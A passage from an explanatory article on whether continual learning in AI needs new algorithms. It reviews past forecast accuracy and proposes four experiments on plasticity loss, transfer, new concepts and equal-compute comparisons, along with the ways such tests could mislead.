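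Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd says he made his own early errors because progress had sped up after 2024 and he gave too much weight to the chance that it would slow down again.

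If Douglas's forecast is off by as much as company leaders' forecasts were, continual learning should take one to three times as long as he said, arriving between now and the end of 2028. This adjustment is rough because Todd measured errors on benchmark scores, revenue and similar quantities that frozen models were already improving, whereas continual learning has no agreed scale.

The missed forecast about mathematics is the closest parallel, because solving a famous problem is also a single event. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, but existing methods crossed it. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that continual learning needs a breakthrough, and also confident claims that Oak Lab will fail, since people who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate how soon someone will find a better algorithm.

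Vague wording makes forecasts hard to learn from. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades 69 of its past forecasts, of which 33 came true and 13 partly did. One from 2018, close to the present dispute, was that deep learning would keep dominating without major alternatives. The graders marked it partly right but noted that it was unclear how to evaluate it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a better format, giving an easier task about 80% probability and a harder one about 20% in each of five categories. Its easier game forecast specifies a video game as hard as Pokémon, played at the level of a typical ten-year-old without special fine-tuning.

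### Four tests

The two views predict different results in at least four experiments. Nobody has run any of them in full.

| Test | Measure | Would favour the new-algorithms view | Would favour the incremental view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One agent learns from one stream for months | Speed at learning new skills, and scores on old ones | Agents using standard methods lose one or the other, while an agent with a new rule keeps both | Notes, or standard training with modest repairs, keep both |
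| 2. Models 100 times larger train until they lose plasticity | Tokens before learning gets worse | Onset falls far behind model size, and modest repairs stop working | Onset keeps up with size, or modest repairs prevent the decline |
| 3. Agents do work that needs concepts missing from pre-training | Success on unseen problems | Only agents with a new rule master the work | Notes or ordinary fine-tuning are enough |
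| 4. New and standard algorithms get equal resources | Score for the same computation, energy and tuning | The new rule's lead holds or grows with size | Well-tuned standard training draws level |

### One agent, one stream, many months

In the first test, each agent would get the same job, such as running a small firm's office for six months, and an identical computer with fixed memory and a power limit. Events would arrive once and in order. An agent could use its memory for notes, a replay buffer or a step size for every weight, but nobody could change the agent's settings after the test began.

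Each month, examiners would copy the agent, teach the copy something unfamiliar, such as a new accounting program, and count the attempts it needed. They would delete the copy after testing and run the same test on a copy saved on the first day. Suppose the first-day copy needs 200 attempts. If the six-month copy needs 150, experience has helped it learn faster, and if it needs 300, the agent has probably lost plasticity. Examiners would also test old skills before the copy made any updates, so that they wouldn't mistake quick relearning for memory.

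Two quantities from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the July 2026 benchmark, would summarise the results:

- backward transfer = average of (final score on a task − score just after learning it)
- forward transfer = average of (score on a task just before training on it − the untrained model's score)

If an agent scored 90% on invoices when it learned them and 82% at the end, that task contributes −8 points to backward transfer. If it scored 45% on payroll before any payroll training, and the untrained model scored 40%, payroll contributes 5 points to forward transfer. The Berkeley researchers consider forward transfer the clearer signal, because an agent can score well on it only by learning something that carries over.

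The test should include a robot as well as an office assistant. Shibhansh Dohare, the lead author of the *Nature* study, told Transformer that people who post about AI often think only of language models, while many academics think of all AI systems. A robot that updated its weights ten times a second would make about 157 million updates in six months, ten times as many as the longest ImageNet runs in that study.

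*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, lists two benchmarks that each test part of the question. SkillFlow gives an agent a sequence of 166 tasks from 20 families and measures how well it finds, repairs and reuses skills. The skills are stored in the software around the model, so the benchmark doesn't test changes to the weights. The CoTTA protocol does update the weights on a changing stream of data, using a teacher network's guesses in place of correct answers. It measures retention and the build-up of errors, but the system doesn't choose actions to earn rewards.

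The interactivity task from the theory papers comes closest to an endless stream. Lewandowski and colleagues show that an agent pursuing interactivity changes its own conditions as its policy changes, so no experimenter has to decide when a new task begins. But the task doesn't involve useful work or test old skills.

State of AI Report predicts that by its 2027 edition, some agent will work for customers for a month and then fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with the same underlying model. A company would need about 200 comparable tasks before the month and 200 after it to tell whether a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10% was more than luck. If the forecast comes true, it will show that agents can learn on the job, but not which view is right, because an agent could improve by keeping better notes, and the forecast doesn't require it to retain old skills.

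### A scaling law at a hundred times the size

Zyphra's largest model had 314 million weights, so the second test needs a model with about 31 billion. At that size, the three curves that Zyphra's researchers fitted to their data predict that plasticity loss will begin at about 1 trillion tokens (logarithmic curve), about 31 trillion (power law), and nearly 60 trillion (straight line).

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so reaching 31 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Leading companies can probably afford that, since a typical Claude model released in 2026 used somewhere below 10²⁶, but a university cannot. A first run could use a model with 3 billion weights, which would take about a seventieth as many operations. For that model, the power law predicts onset at 4.6 trillion tokens, the logarithmic curve at 0.8 trillion, and the straight line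 at nearly 6 trillion. The run could rule out either the power law or the logarithmic curve, but it probably couldn't separate the power law from the straight line.

If plasticity loss sets in at 31 trillion tokens, it matters more for a shared model than for a single agent. A busy agent that reads 5 million tokens a day would take about 17,000 years to reach that point, while a shared model learning from 100,000 such agents would take about two months. But Zyphra's models learned from batches. An agent that updates after every event makes many more updates per token, so it may lose plasticity much sooner.

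The published study is the closest benchmark, but it tested only standard settings. The larger test would need at least three versions of each model: one with standard settings, one with the best modest repairs and one with a new learning rule. Choosing the repairs on small models and keeping them fixed as the models grow would show whether they still work at larger scales.

### Concepts that pre-training did not supply

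The third test is the hardest to design, because a model can assemble most new ideas from old ones. Suppose a simulated factory's presses fail whenever their hot hours since the last service exceed their cold hours by 50. No textbook contains that rule, but it only requires subtraction, so a frozen model might work it out from its notes.

A stricter method is to remove a whole subject from the pre-training data. Researchers could, for example, filter out all text about probability, train a model on the rest, and then have it set insurance prices for several months. Filtering would be imperfect, so before the pricing began they would have to check that the model couldn't already solve simple problems about odds. They would have to pre-train all the models themselves, but they would need to anyway, because Javed says his algorithms must run from the start of training.

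Four agents would then do the same work with the same computation:

- a frozen model that keeps its own notes
- a frozen model with a textbook chapter on probability in its context
- a model that updates its weights by ordinary fine-tuning, with replay
- a model that updates its weights by a new rule

If the textbook agent succeeds but the note-taker fails, the frozen model can use the concept but can't discover it, and training it to take better notes might help. If both frozen agents fail and ordinary fine-tuning works, Sutton is right that weights must change, but existing learning rules can change them. The results would support the full new-algorithms view only if the fourth agent alone succeeded.

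*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes closest to a deciding test, since it compares keeping notes with updating weights on the same model and gives every method the same amount of computation at each stage. But its tasks came from standard benchmarks and changing facts, which seldom require a new concept. It also tested only one model, which had 8 billion weights and its reasoning mode turned off, and the researchers warn that the methods might compare differently in larger or reasoning models.

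Two benchmarks in *Continual Learning in Transition* test memory alone. OAKS feeds a system a stream of facts that may change repeatedly and measures how long the system takes to catch up. MemoryBench simulates user feedback across several subjects and languages. Both would show whether a memory system works, but neither includes a system that updates its weights for comparison.

### Equal computation, energy and tuning

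In the fourth test, researchers would train networks of several sizes with a new rule, such as learned step sizes, and with a well-tuned standard method. They would measure energy at the power socket, because counting arithmetic operations leaves out the energy used to move data. They would compare scores both at equal experience and at equal computation, because the choice between the two strongly affected how streaming agents fared against SAC.

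Equal tuning means giving both methods the same number of trial runs, on tasks that don't appear in the final comparison. The computation used in those runs belongs in each method's total. If a standard method needs 20 trial runs and a self-adjusting one needs two, each followed by a full run of the same length, they use 21 and three runs in total. The self-adjusting method could then use seven times as much computation per run and still match the standard method's total. This difference matters more for an agent that learns for years, because it can't complete 20 trial lifetimes first.

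Farias and Jozefiak's comparison of remedies for plasticity loss is the best existing example of how to do the tuning, and the streaming studies have compared methods at equal computation. All of this work used small networks, and none of it measured energy. As far as outsiders can tell, Oak Lab's published comparison has none of these controls.

If Javed is right that results on the new path must get worse before they get better, an early defeat would prove little. The fair test is to track how the gap changes as networks grow, up to a deadline. Late 2028 would be reasonable, based on the founders' own hopes.

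### How the tests could mislead

A weak baseline is the easiest way to get a false result. For example, FADE's large lead over AdamW on handwritten characters almost vanished when the researchers tried a well-chosen fixed decay rate on the last layer. So each side should tune its rival's entry, or at least approve the settings, before the final run.

Artificial boundaries between tasks can bias a test in either direction. Abrupt changes of task make standard training look worse than gradual changes would. But a clear boundary also signals when to reset, save a copy or switch adapters, and such signals are rare in real life. Bing Liu told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving. A fair test would use a stream that mixes gradual and sudden changes and repeats some old situations,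 with none of them labelled.

Test material can leak into pre-training, which is why the third test needs a filtered or invented subject. It can also leak during the test. Transformer reported computer scientist Yejin Choi's point that students learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin", and that a model which keeps learning after release mixes them. Testing copies of the model and then deleting them solves the problem for skills. A subtler leak occurs when researchers use test scores to choose which version of a model continues. In the July benchmark, the version that did best on the current task went on to the next stage, but nobody grades every version of an agent at work.

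Long runs are also hard to evaluate, because running one agent for six months gives a single result, however many tasks it does. Chan notes that many existing evaluations assume one static model, whereas agents that learn separately will become different from one another. Running ten agents with each method, in ten different offices, would show whether the methods differ more than agents using the same method do.

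The last risk is that each side will label the winning method to suit its own position. If a transformer with continual backpropagation won the first test, both sides could claim victory. The earlier definition would count it as a new algorithm, but both sides would have to agree on that definition, or a better one, before seeing the results. They should also list the borderline methods by name in advance, with the side each would count for, and rerun the winner without its disputed part. If its lead disappears, the disputed part was responsible, and the list shows which side gets the credit.
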